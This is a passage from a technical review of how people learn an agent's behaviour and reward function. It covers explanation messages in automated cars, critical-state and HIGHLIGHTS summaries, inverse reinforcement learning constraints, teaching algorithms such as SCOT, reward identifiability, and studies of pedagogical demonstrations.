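An explanation of a single action requires less of the observer. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. The study used a simple rule for choosing what to explain: for three groups, a voice announced every automatic braking in advance. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and the third a message that combined the two. A fourth group heard no message.

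The students who heard only that the car was braking drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard the combined message. Koo and his co-authors suspect that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Messages that gave the reason led drivers to rate the car more highly on a scale made up of "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". The combined message made drivers feel worse, perhaps because it gave them too much to think about at once.

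These results need to be replicated. Only one of six driving measures, running over the road edge, showed a significant effect, and the students were all under 30. The mood scores are also inconsistent. The paper defines higher scores as more positive, but the group it describes as feeling least positive has a higher average than the group it describes as most positive.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased people's trust in automated cars only when given before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. This finding is about trust, which can rise without passengers understanding the car any better.

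A driver who gets the message "Obstacle ahead" learns what the car has detected, which she could not learn from its reward function. Knowing that the car puts safety first would not explain why it is braking on a road that looks empty to her. Explaining a single action also requires no training beforehand, but it covers only one moment. The driver doesn't learn whether the car would brake as hard with a lorry close behind, because that depends on how it weighs one collision against another. She needs another message next time, and in an emergency she may not have time to take it in.

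### Showing the policy where the choice matters

Nobody can study a whole policy, but a person can look at what an agent does in a few well-chosen states. Two methods choose states in which the agent's action makes a large difference, and both can use Q-values to do so. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

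Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

best Q-value − average Q-value > t

The designer sets the threshold t. If only the policy is available, the designer can instead look for states of low entropy, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This works if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice hardly matters. Without such training, an agent may pick one action with near certainty everywhere, so that every state looks critical. Huang and her co-authors found that using Q-values was more reliable in practice.

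Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, subtract the worst Q-value instead of the average:

importance = best Q-value − worst Q-value

The two rules can rank states differently, as in this invented example with four actions per state:

| State | Q-values | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing much at stake | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| One disastrous action | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
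| Only one good action | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 |

A car on a road beside a cliff has many acceptable actions and one terrible one, which a competent driver would never consider. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state the same score as a true emergency. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this measure may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions.

Huang and her co-authors tested whether critical states help people decide when to take control. They trained two neural networks to steer a simulated car along a highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and took the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw both cars in these ten states,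 in random states or in one minute of continuous driving.

People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse car than from the better one. The other two groups did not make this distinction. The critical-states group was also less inclined to take control from either car. They reported more trust in the better car too, but this difference was not significant, so the evidence comes mainly from what people said they would do in particular situations.

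A separate study with 72 people used the video game Pong and critical states that the researchers put together by hand. Participants trusted the agent significantly less if one of these states showed it making a wrong move. Leaving out an important state or including an unimportant one had no significant effect on their trust. People apparently notice a wrong move more easily than a missing state. This is a weakness of the method, because a missing state may mean that the agent hasn't learned that the situation is dangerous. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take control in a critical state, although the agent didn't need their help.

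HIGHLIGHTS makes a short video of an agent's most important moments. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games of a version of Pac-Man and kept the five clips that scored highest for importance. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states, most of them from before the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the video and replaces that clip only if the new state scores higher, which makes the video less likely to repeat similar moments.

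The researchers made videos of three AI players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people saw the players in pairs and chose which one should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. People misjudged the best player from the opening clips, probably because it took more risks early on. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

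In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs. The more varied films beat ordinary HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, where the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high. People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short film may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

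Both methods answer questions about competence better than a reward function does. Two Pac-Man players can have the same reward function even if one is far better at earning the reward, so knowing the reward function wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A safety driver likewise needs to know which situations a car can handle. Huang's thesis treats the two purposes separately, teaching people a robot's objectives so they can anticipate its actions and using critical states to show them which situations it can handle. But both selection rules depend on what the agent has learned. A poorly trained agent has unreliable Q-values, so its film may leave out the situations in which it is most dangerous.

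Neither team asked people to predict an agent's next move, so their studies don't show whether critical states or HIGHLIGHTS would prepare an observer for new situations as well as knowing the reward would. They may not, because a high-stakes state can reveal very little about an agent's priorities. If a delivery robot turns away from a staircase, the observer learns that it avoids falling, which she would have guessed. If it takes a two-action detour around mud, it gains only one point, so that choice would score low under both rules. But the observer learns from it that avoiding a patch of mud matters more to the robot than saving two steps.

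### What prediction from a reward function requires

The weights predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent usually finds a route close to the best one. Occasional random errors do little harm, and models of inverse planning allow for them through β. Systematic errors are worse. A robot that plans only three steps ahead may walk into mud that a better planner would avoid, and an observer who knows its weights will wrongly expect it to avoid the mud every time. A learned agent may not even pursue its stated reward.

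An observer who doesn't know all the features may also attribute a choice to the wrong feature. Suppose a delivery robot avoids a street because the mobile signal there is weak. A pedestrian may notice a puddle and conclude that the robot dislikes water, which will affect her predictions for every other street with a puddle. Critical states also require knowledge, because Huang and her co-authors assume that the observer is an expert at the task. That assumption is more realistic for someone supervising a self-driving car than for someone overseeing a more complex system.

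Finally, the observer has to be able to work out the agent's actions from its reward function. Anyone can learn a chess program's goal, but few people can predict its next move, because finding the best move is hard. A reward function is short because it leaves this planning to the observer. She can compare two routes on a small grid by eye, but if a warehouse robot has a hundred items to collect, she probably can't work out its route and would do better with a display of its next few stops.

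Planning also depends on knowing what the agent's actions do. Baker and his co-authors gave their models the cost of each movement and the rule that every action has its intended result. They did not tell participants either one, and they say future research should test whether people make such assumptions. The assumptions seem safe for a circle in a maze, but someone who doesn't know that a real robot's wheels slip on wet leaves can have its reward weights exactly right and still predict the wrong path.

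## What a demonstration reveals about a reward function

When the delivery robot takes a two-action detour around mud, an observer learns that the detour scores at least as well as the straight route under the robot's reward function. This gives her an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and every other route she compares with the detour gives her another. Strict IRL keeps only the weights that satisfy all of them. The inequalities show how much an observer who reasoned perfectly could learn from a demonstration, which helps in deciding what to show her. They also show what she could not learn from any number of demonstrations.

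### From a route to an inequality

A route's feature counts are the number of times each reward feature occurs along it. The detour around the mud has no mud, no recharges and eight actions, while the straight route has one patch of mud, no recharges and six actions. A route's total reward is the sum of each count times its weight, or w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of counts. If rewards shrink with time, later features count for less. If actions have uncertain outcomes, μ contains average counts.

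The route shown has to score at least as well as any alternative:

w · (μ of the route shown − μ of the alternative) ≥ 0

The detour has one patch of mud fewer than the straight route and two more actions, so −w(mud) + 2w(action) ≥ 0. In other words, crossing mud costs the robot at least as much as two actions. The robot's other three choices work in the same way:

| Demonstration | Mud, recharges, actions | Alternative | Conclusion if an action is worth −1 |
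|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a two-action detour around mud | 0, 0, 8 | 1, 0, 6 | Mud weight is −2 or lower |
| Goes through mud, refusing a four-action detour | 1, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 10 | Mud weight is −4 or higher |
| Makes a two-action detour to a station | 0, 1, 8 | 0, 0, 6 | Recharging weight is 2 or higher |
| Passes a station four actions away | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 1, 10 | Recharging weight is 4 or lower |

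The true weights, −3 and 3.5, are inside these ranges. As before, the straight route in the second row crosses only one patch of mud.

### The behaviour equivalence class

Each inequality defines a half-space. A plane through the point where all the weights are zero divides the possible weights in two, and the observer keeps the weights on one side. The weights that survive every such division form the behaviour equivalence class. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this class for a policy as all the weights under which the policy is optimal. For a demonstration ξ of a policy π, they use only the steps in the demonstration:

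BEC(ξ | π) = all w such that w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0, for every step (s, a) in ξ and every action b

Here μ(s, a) stands for the expected feature counts if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The formula compares each action in the demonstration with every other action the agent could have taken in that state. Lee and colleagues say that this is efficient to compute and that changing several actions at once often adds only redundant constraints. But the formula doesn't compare the demonstration with every possible route, so it can keep some weights that a full comparison would rule out. Using it also requires knowing the agent's policy in states off the route, which a teacher knows but an observer usually doesn't. People probably compare the route with what they expected the agent to do.

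To measure how much a demonstration narrows the possibilities, Lee and colleagues rescale each set of weights so that their squares add up to 1. With three features, every candidate is then a point on the surface of a sphere, and the demonstration is more informative the less of the surface it leaves. If the observer starts with no preference among the points and also notices that the robot never takes pointless extra actions, these are the shares that remain:

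| Demonstrations seen | Share of the sphere left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Detour around mud | 7.4% |
| Both mud runs | 3.5% |
| Both mud runs and both station runs | 0.4% |

The two mud runs do not constrain the recharging weight at all, even though an area of 3.5% sounds small. The area measures total uncertainty without showing which weights are still uncertain.

A demonstration usually leaves a larger class than the policy behind it, because it covers fewer states. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell beside it is grey and the rest are white. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent avoids the grey cell even when it starts in the top right corner and has to go all the way round. For the long way to be at least as good, the weights have to satisfy

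w(grey) ≤ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × w(white) = 2.539 × w(white)

White cells can't have a positive weight either, or the agent would put off reaching the goal to collect more reward. These two inequalities define the policy's whole class, and a single run from the top right corner establishes both. A run from another starting point shows only that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, so the two could be equally bad.

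### Why an empty street is uninformative

On a street with no mud and no recharging station, the robot goes straight to its destination. No route involves mud or recharging, so the weights for both drop out of the inequalities. An observer learns only that actions don't earn reward, which leaves half the sphere of possible weights. The same happens on a very muddy street if all the routes cross the same number of mud patches.

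The observer learns little more from a street with an obvious choice. If the robot goes through one patch of mud to avoid a twenty-action detour, the observer learns only that the mud weight is no lower than −20. A choice is most informative when the alternative is almost as good for the agent as the route it takes.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, give the example of an agent that prefers shaded roads. From one starting point, it must choose between a shaded road and an unshaded one, so its choice shows this preference clearly. From a second, an observer learns only how the agent compares road lengths, and from a third, she learns nothing. The agent behaves optimally in all three runs, so the teacher has to choose the starting point carefully.

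### Removing as many weights as possible

Machine teaching studies how a teacher who already knows a model can choose examples from which a learner will recover it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the advantage of choosing examples this way with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, using examples labelled as above or below it. The learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which points to have labelled, because each answer can then halve the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

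The two mud runs in the table also fall on either side of a threshold. The teacher can narrow the gap between them by putting three patches of mud on the straight route. This robot will then take an eight-action detour but not a ten-action one, so the observer can place the mud weight between −3.33 and −2.67.

The teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give the example of teaching the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner that fits the data exactly. If the learner shrinks its estimates towards zero, the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate. Teaching methods for IRL assume a learner that applies the inequalities correctly, but people apply them only approximately.

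Cakmak and Lopes developed a method for choosing such demonstrations. They generate many random weight vectors within fixed limits and measure the learner's remaining uncertainty as the fraction of these vectors that satisfy all the inequalities so far. The program tries every possible starting point, chooses the demonstration that reduces this fraction most, and repeats. They sketch a proof that, for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, choosing demonstrations one at a time in this way is close to optimal. The usual form of this result guarantees that the chosen demonstrations remove at least 63% of the volume of weights that the best set of the same size could remove.

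In tests on four navigation tasks, a program chose where demonstrations should start. In one task, all terrain carried the same penalty, and the program chose the most distant starting point from which two routes to the goal were equally long. In another, dark terrain carried a larger penalty, and the program chose a starting point where the extra length of one route balanced the extra penalty on the other. An algorithm that learned from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on these two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two, which had two possible goals.

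Few people choose demonstrations this well without advice. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot with as few informative demonstrations as they could. Only 5 of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were advised to start where the alternatives were also good options. The advice reduced average uncertainty in all four tasks, but significantly in only one. Some people assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal. An engineer who picks a few demonstrations to explain a robot to colleagues may well make the same mistakes.

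### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum found several problems with measuring volume. The teacher has to decide when the remaining volume is small enough, but a small volume doesn't guarantee that the learner will act well. Estimates based on random samples also become unreliable when there are many features.

Ties cause another problem. Suppose the straight route crosses two patches of mud and the detour adds six actions. This robot then loses 12 points on either route, so a teacher may show it taking either. A learner who sees both can conclude that the penalty for one patch is exactly the penalty for three actions. The remaining weights form a curve on the sphere, which has no area, so the volume method gives an uncertainty of zero even though the learner may know nothing about recharging.

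Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volume. It looks for a small set of demonstrations that imposes the same limits on the weights as the whole policy:

1. Find the optimal policy for the true weights, and the expected feature counts for every action in every state.
2. Write down all the half-spaces that define the policy's behaviour equivalence class.
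3. Remove the redundant ones, using linear programming to check whether dropping a half-space would change the class.
4. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting point and work out which of the remaining half-spaces it establishes.
5. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

For the delivery robot, suppose the list contains the four inequalities in the first table and the requirement that actions do not earn reward. That requirement is redundant because the mud weight has to be at least four times the action weight and at most twice it, which is impossible if the action weight is positive. Four inequalities remain, and each run in the table covers one. Suppose the teacher can also use a street with a two-action detour around mud and, further on, a station four actions out of the way. A run there covers two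 inequalities. A second street with a four-action detour and a station two actions away covers the other two, so SCOT needs two runs instead of four. Brown and Niekum choose among starting points in a single environment, but runs on different streets can be combined because they all constrain the same weights.

They compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations. An IRL algorithm learned from each set, and they counted how often the resulting policy chose a wrong action:

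| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.97 seconds |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 seconds |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | about 0 seconds |

SCOT took about a second, compared with nearly three hours for the volume method. It didn't use fewer demonstrations than the volume method, because that method stopped too early and left its learner with many mistakes. SCOT used about as many demonstrations as random choice but taught the policy much more accurately. Removing redundant half-spaces reduced the number of demonstrations from 67 to 17.

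Brown and Niekum state that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible set, assuming the demonstrations contain no errors. This seems to be a mistake, because that factor applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of choices. When everything has to be covered, the standard guarantee for a greedy algorithm is weaker and depends on the number of items. SCOT still covers every half-space, but it may use more demonstrations than their guarantee suggests.

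They also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, like an engineer who picks a situation and asks what the robot would do. In 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the situations where it risked losing the most reward did nearly as well as SCOT. A learner that asked about the situations where it was least sure of the right action did no better than one that asked at random.

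Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both teaching methods choose their demonstrations without feedback from the learner.

### When the learner knows that someone chose the examples

A learner can infer more than the inequalities alone imply if it knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative. Suppose the robot shows only a two-action detour around mud. If the robot were willing to take a twenty-action detour, a good teacher would probably have shown that instead, so a very large penalty for mud becomes less likely.

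Brown and Niekum include this reasoning in Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, their algorithm works out which demonstrations SCOT would have chosen and compares them with the ones it received. It then multiplies the ordinary likelihood by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the difference in how informative the two sets are and λ is the learner's confidence that the teacher chose well. When λ is 0, this is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, the algorithm learned more from SCOT's demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. Demonstrations that nobody had selected could mislead such a learner, because it would read meaning into what was missing.

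### What demonstrations leave open

Even a perfect learner with unlimited demonstrations can't always recover the exact reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguities that come from how one writes the reward and those that a better experiment could remove.

The scale of the reward belongs to the first kind, since only the ratio of the weights matters. Amin and Singh compare changing the scale to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also prove that adding the same constant to the reward for every state makes no difference. Together, these results mean that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Adding a constant makes no difference only if the agent keeps receiving it forever. If the delivery robot earned an extra point per action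 only until it arrived, that point would cancel the penalty for each action, and the robot would have no reason to hurry.

Strict IRL can also never rule out the all-zero reward function, because if nothing matters to an agent, every action is optimal, including the ones the observer has seen. Lee and colleagues exclude it by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which also fixes the scale. An observer who uses probabilities can reject it too, because an indifferent robot choosing between two routes at random would take the better one ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

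Potential-based shaping is harder to notice. Assign a number, called a potential, to each state, and give the agent an extra reward at each step:

extra reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the present state

where γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, ignore discounting and let the potential be 0 at the robot's starting point and 6 at its destination. Whichever route it takes, the gains and losses along the way add up to 6. The straight route through the mud now scores −3 instead of −9 and the two-action detour scores −2 instead of −8, so the detour is still better by one point. An observer who believes that the robot enjoys getting closer to its destination will never see it make a choice that proves her wrong. An observer who knows that only mud, recharging and actions count doesn't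 have this problem, because no combination of those three weights gives a reward for getting closer.

An observer can't learn the weight of a feature that never varies between the available routes, such as recharging on a street without a station. Two features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every patch of mud is also in the shade, the observer can infer from the two mud runs that the combined penalty for mud and shade is between two and four actions, but not how much each contributes. Both problems disappear if the teacher finds a street where the features vary separately.

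### How different environments narrow the possibilities

Amin and Singh study an experimenter who doesn't know the reward function but can choose the environments in which she observes the agent. They compare her to a psychologist who designs mazes for a mouse. In their model, each state has a reward, and she sees the agent's whole policy in every environment. If she can choose where each action leads, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from scale and an added constant. The exception is an agent with a constant reward, which may behave in any way. If she must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is still close to the best strategy. An engineer who can build test streets for a delivery robot is in a similar position, although she sees single runs instead of whole policies.

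Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that sometimes takes worse actions, with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss increases. Such an agent reveals more than one that always takes the best action, because the frequency of each action shows how much worse it is. But even if an observer knows all these frequencies in one environment, she can't recover the reward function. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the following reward function would produce exactly the same behaviour:

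reward(s, a) = τ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and τ measures how random its choices are. With 25 squares and four actions in each, there are 100 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the observer has only 75 independent facts. This leaves 25 unknowns, one value of v for each square. Changing v has the same effect as potential-based shaping.

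An observer has difficulty separating the reward for an action from the reward for what follows. A robot may step onto a square because it values the square or because the square leads somewhere else. If a new wall blocks the way beyond and the robot still steps there, it probably values the square itself. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to an added constant. Two environments with almost the same layout may not differ enough.

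This result is consistent with Ng's because Cao and colleagues assume that an action in a given state earns the same reward in both environments. A shaping reward depends on where the agent ends up, so it generally breaks that assumption when the environment changes. If rewards may depend on the next state, shaping remains possible in every environment but doesn't affect an optimal agent's choices.

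The theorems also assume that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a 2024 paper on agents that discount differently, notes that all the earlier work it lists, including the result by Cao and colleagues, makes this assumption. An agent that put much more weight on the present than on every later moment would need a separate analysis.

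### Which ambiguities matter for prediction

When several reward functions fit the data, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests judging the ambiguity by the task the reward function is needed for. If all of them would lead to the same result in that task, there is no need to choose between them.

An observer can predict an agent that always acts optimally without knowing the scale of its reward or any shaping, but both may matter for a less capable agent. If an agent makes random errors, it makes fewer of them when its rewards are larger relative to that randomness, so the scale helps to predict how reliable it will be. Shaping can change the behaviour of a robot that plans only three steps ahead, because a reward for getting closer to a destination may guide it there from more than three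 steps away.

The remaining range of weights matters when different weights within it would lead the robot to make different choices in a new situation. The range from the two mud runs, −4 to −2, is enough to predict the robot's choices about a single patch, but not every choice about three. If the observer has never seen the robot near a recharging station, she knows nothing about the weight on recharging and has no basis for predicting what the robot will do when it meets a station.

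These differences are easy to miss if one tests a method only in the environment where the learner saw the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum prove that any weights in the policy's behaviour equivalence class lead the learner to an optimal policy, unless they make the reward the same everywhere. But the proof covers only the environment that defines the class. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work on IRL also aimed to reproduce behaviour in the environments presented, not to generalise to new tasks.

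To predict a robot's behaviour on unfamiliar terrain, an engineer needs demonstrations in which the important features vary separately and the robot chooses between routes with nearly equal rewards. The closer the rewards, the more precisely a perfect learner can determine the reward weights. A person may learn less from such a close choice than from a clearer one, because people can hardly tell nearly equal routes apart.

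## Choosing demonstrations for people, who infer only approximately

A teacher choosing demonstrations for people needs a model of how their inferences differ from a perfect learner's. People seem to have a rough version of such a model already, because they act differently when they want someone to learn from watching them.

### How people act when they want to teach

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she makes sure that he sees her do it, so that he learns to keep raw chicken away from other food.

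Their model of teaching has three stages. An agent who is simply doing a task usually takes the best actions but sometimes makes mistakes. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the agent's route. A teacher then chooses a route according to what this observer would conclude from it:

P(teacher takes route | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | route)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the route that is clearest to the observer. At α = 0 she picks a route at random, and when α is large she almost always takes the clearest one.

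Suppose a person can reach goal A by two equally good routes, one of which passes close to goal B. Someone heading for B occasionally ends up on one of these routes by mistake, more often on the one near B. With invented numbers, and ignoring all other routes, the model gives:

| Route to A | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Observer's belief in A | Teacher's choice, α = 1 | Teacher's choice, α = 10 |
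|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 46% | 19% |
| Away from B | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 54% | 81% |

This is the same preference for clear routes as in legible motion, but the model also applies to a whole reward function.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the right goal. They asked the other group, the teachers, to show a partner where the goal was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would prefer a particular approach. Teachers took that approach an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They did so even though arriving at a goal was enough to reveal it. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

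The second experiment used a reward function with several features. Fifty-eight people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe, but only one group knew that another person would learn from their route.

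People who were not teaching took efficient routes. Teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and tended to stay on them even when they could have used white tiles. They also went back and forth between safe tiles, returning to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were not teaching. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

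Ho and colleagues then ran an existing algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, on the routes. It searches for the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from the teachers' routes. The algorithm doesn't account for teaching, so the improvement must have come from the routes themselves.

People learn more from these routes too. In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 routes from the second experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for teachers' routes. They also told some observers that their partner was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. This raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, but raised confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point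 scale, about as much as seeing a teacher's route did. Telling people that they are watching a lesson may therefore make them more confident without making them much more accurate.

Wandering was cheap in this task because extra steps cost no points. A delivery robot that wandered like this would lose reward and, as with a detour taken for legibility, could mislead observers about its priorities. The 2018 model deals with such costs by giving the teacher a combined reward at each step:

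teaching reward = ordinary reward + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function

The weight κ sets how much the teacher will sacrifice for clarity. When κ is zero, she simply does the task.

### Learners who tolerate small differences

Huang and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the robot act optimally in every demonstration. Their program can choose only the environment in which the observer sees the robot act. This suits a simulator, where the designer can put another car wherever it will be most informative. Huang notes in her thesis that robots in the real world rarely have such control over their surroundings.

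Strict IRL assumes an exact learner, but a real observer probably won't reject a candidate reward function that would have produced nearly the same path. Huang and colleagues therefore measure a distance, d, between the path the agent took and the path it would have taken under the candidate. They consider two ways in which an observer might use this distance:

- With a threshold, she keeps every candidate for which d is at most τ and rejects the rest. Huang and colleagues call this the deterministic version.
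- With exponential weighting, she multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(−λd) and rejects none of them. This is the probabilistic version.

Suppose three equally probable candidates are at distances of 0, 0.2 and 1.0 from the path shown. The threshold is 0.3 and the rate λ is 2.

| Candidate | Distance | Exact learner | Threshold | Exponential weighting | Exponential weighting, after a second demonstration with the same distances |
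|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the true one | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For exponential weighting, dividing the three factors 1, 0.67 and 0.14 by their total, 1.81, gives the probabilities. The exact learner has nothing more to learn. The threshold learner can't separate A from B however many demonstrations like this one she sees, so the teacher has to find an environment in which B would produce a clearly different path from A. The exponential learner slowly comes to favour A with either kind of demonstration.

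### Three kinds of distance

The distance can measure reward, physical position or strategy. Reward distance is how much less reward the agent's path earns than the candidate's best path, when both are scored by the candidate reward function. Physical distance, which Huang and colleagues call Euclidean, is the gap between the two paths, averaged over time. Strategy distance is zero if the two paths are of the same type, such as merging in front of another car, and infinite otherwise. The threshold and exponential versions are identical for strategy distance, so there are five approximate models instead of six.

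The delivery robot shows why the choice of distance measure matters. It takes a two-action detour around mud, and an observer wonders whether its mud weight could be −1.9 instead of −3. With a weight of −1.9, the straight route would earn −7.9 and the detour −8, so the robot should have gone straight. The rewards differ by only 0.1, so a learner who compares rewards with a threshold of 0.3 would keep −1.9 as a candidate. A learner who compares positions would probably reject it, because the two routes are easy to tell apart by eye. A learner who compares strategies would probably reject it too, because one route goes through the mud and the other around it.

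Physical distance and strategy distance differ when a car merges behind another. A learner who compares positions may use the size of the gap between the cars to judge how cautious the merging car is, while a learner who compares only strategies ignores the size of the gap.

The exponential model with reward distance is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm for learning from imperfect demonstrators. In maximum-entropy IRL the errors are the demonstrator's, whereas in Huang and colleagues' model they are the observer's.

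Once the program has a model of the learner, it chooses demonstrations greedily, like Cakmak and Lopes's method, but each time it picks the one that makes the true reward function most probable to the learner. It stops after ten demonstrations, or earlier if no other would raise that probability. For a threshold learner who starts with no preference among the candidates, this comes close to the best choice of demonstrations, because each one leads her to reject the same candidates no matter when she sees it.

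The program also needs values for τ and λ. Huang and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the value that produced the most distinct demonstrations, as long as the later ones raised the probability of the true reward function by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. This guess is sensible, but they did not base it on measurements of how people learn.

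### Teaching people how a car drives

The test used a simulated automated car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Huang and colleagues created 21,216 environments by varying the automated car's goal and the other car's position and speed. The reward function had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning and distance from the goal. The researchers gave the automated car one set of weights, which made it "not overly cautious" about other cars, and compared this set with 1,000 random candidate sets.

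In two-thirds of the environments, the car reached its goal without having to deal with the other car. The rest were of three kinds, each with two possible strategies:

| Situation | Environments | One strategy | The other strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging into a lane with another car | 3,536 | Merge in front | Merge behind |
| Coming up behind another car | 1,768 | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
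| Having another car close behind | 1,768 | Speed up | Change lanes |

For the exact learner, the program chose a single demonstration. In that environment, any other candidate weights would have led to a path at least slightly different from the one shown, so an exact learner could identify the correct weights from that demonstration alone. Every set of demonstrations that Huang and colleagues generated, including a random set, was enough to teach a simulated exact learner. The other simulated learners gained very little from the random set. The sets chosen for physical distance worked well for the widest range of learners.

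The researchers then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 30 who couldn't name the car's two possible goals, which left 161 people in six groups, or about 27 in each. One group saw the demonstration chosen for the exact learner, and each of the other five saw the demonstration chosen for a different approximate model.

Each participant then saw six new situations, one for each strategy in the table. Each situation had four possible paths, two for each strategy, and the participant had to pick the one that matched the car's driving style. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and this rating was added to their score if the answer was correct and subtracted if it was wrong. Someone who always guessed with a confidence of 4 would average −2 per question, because three guesses in four would be wrong.

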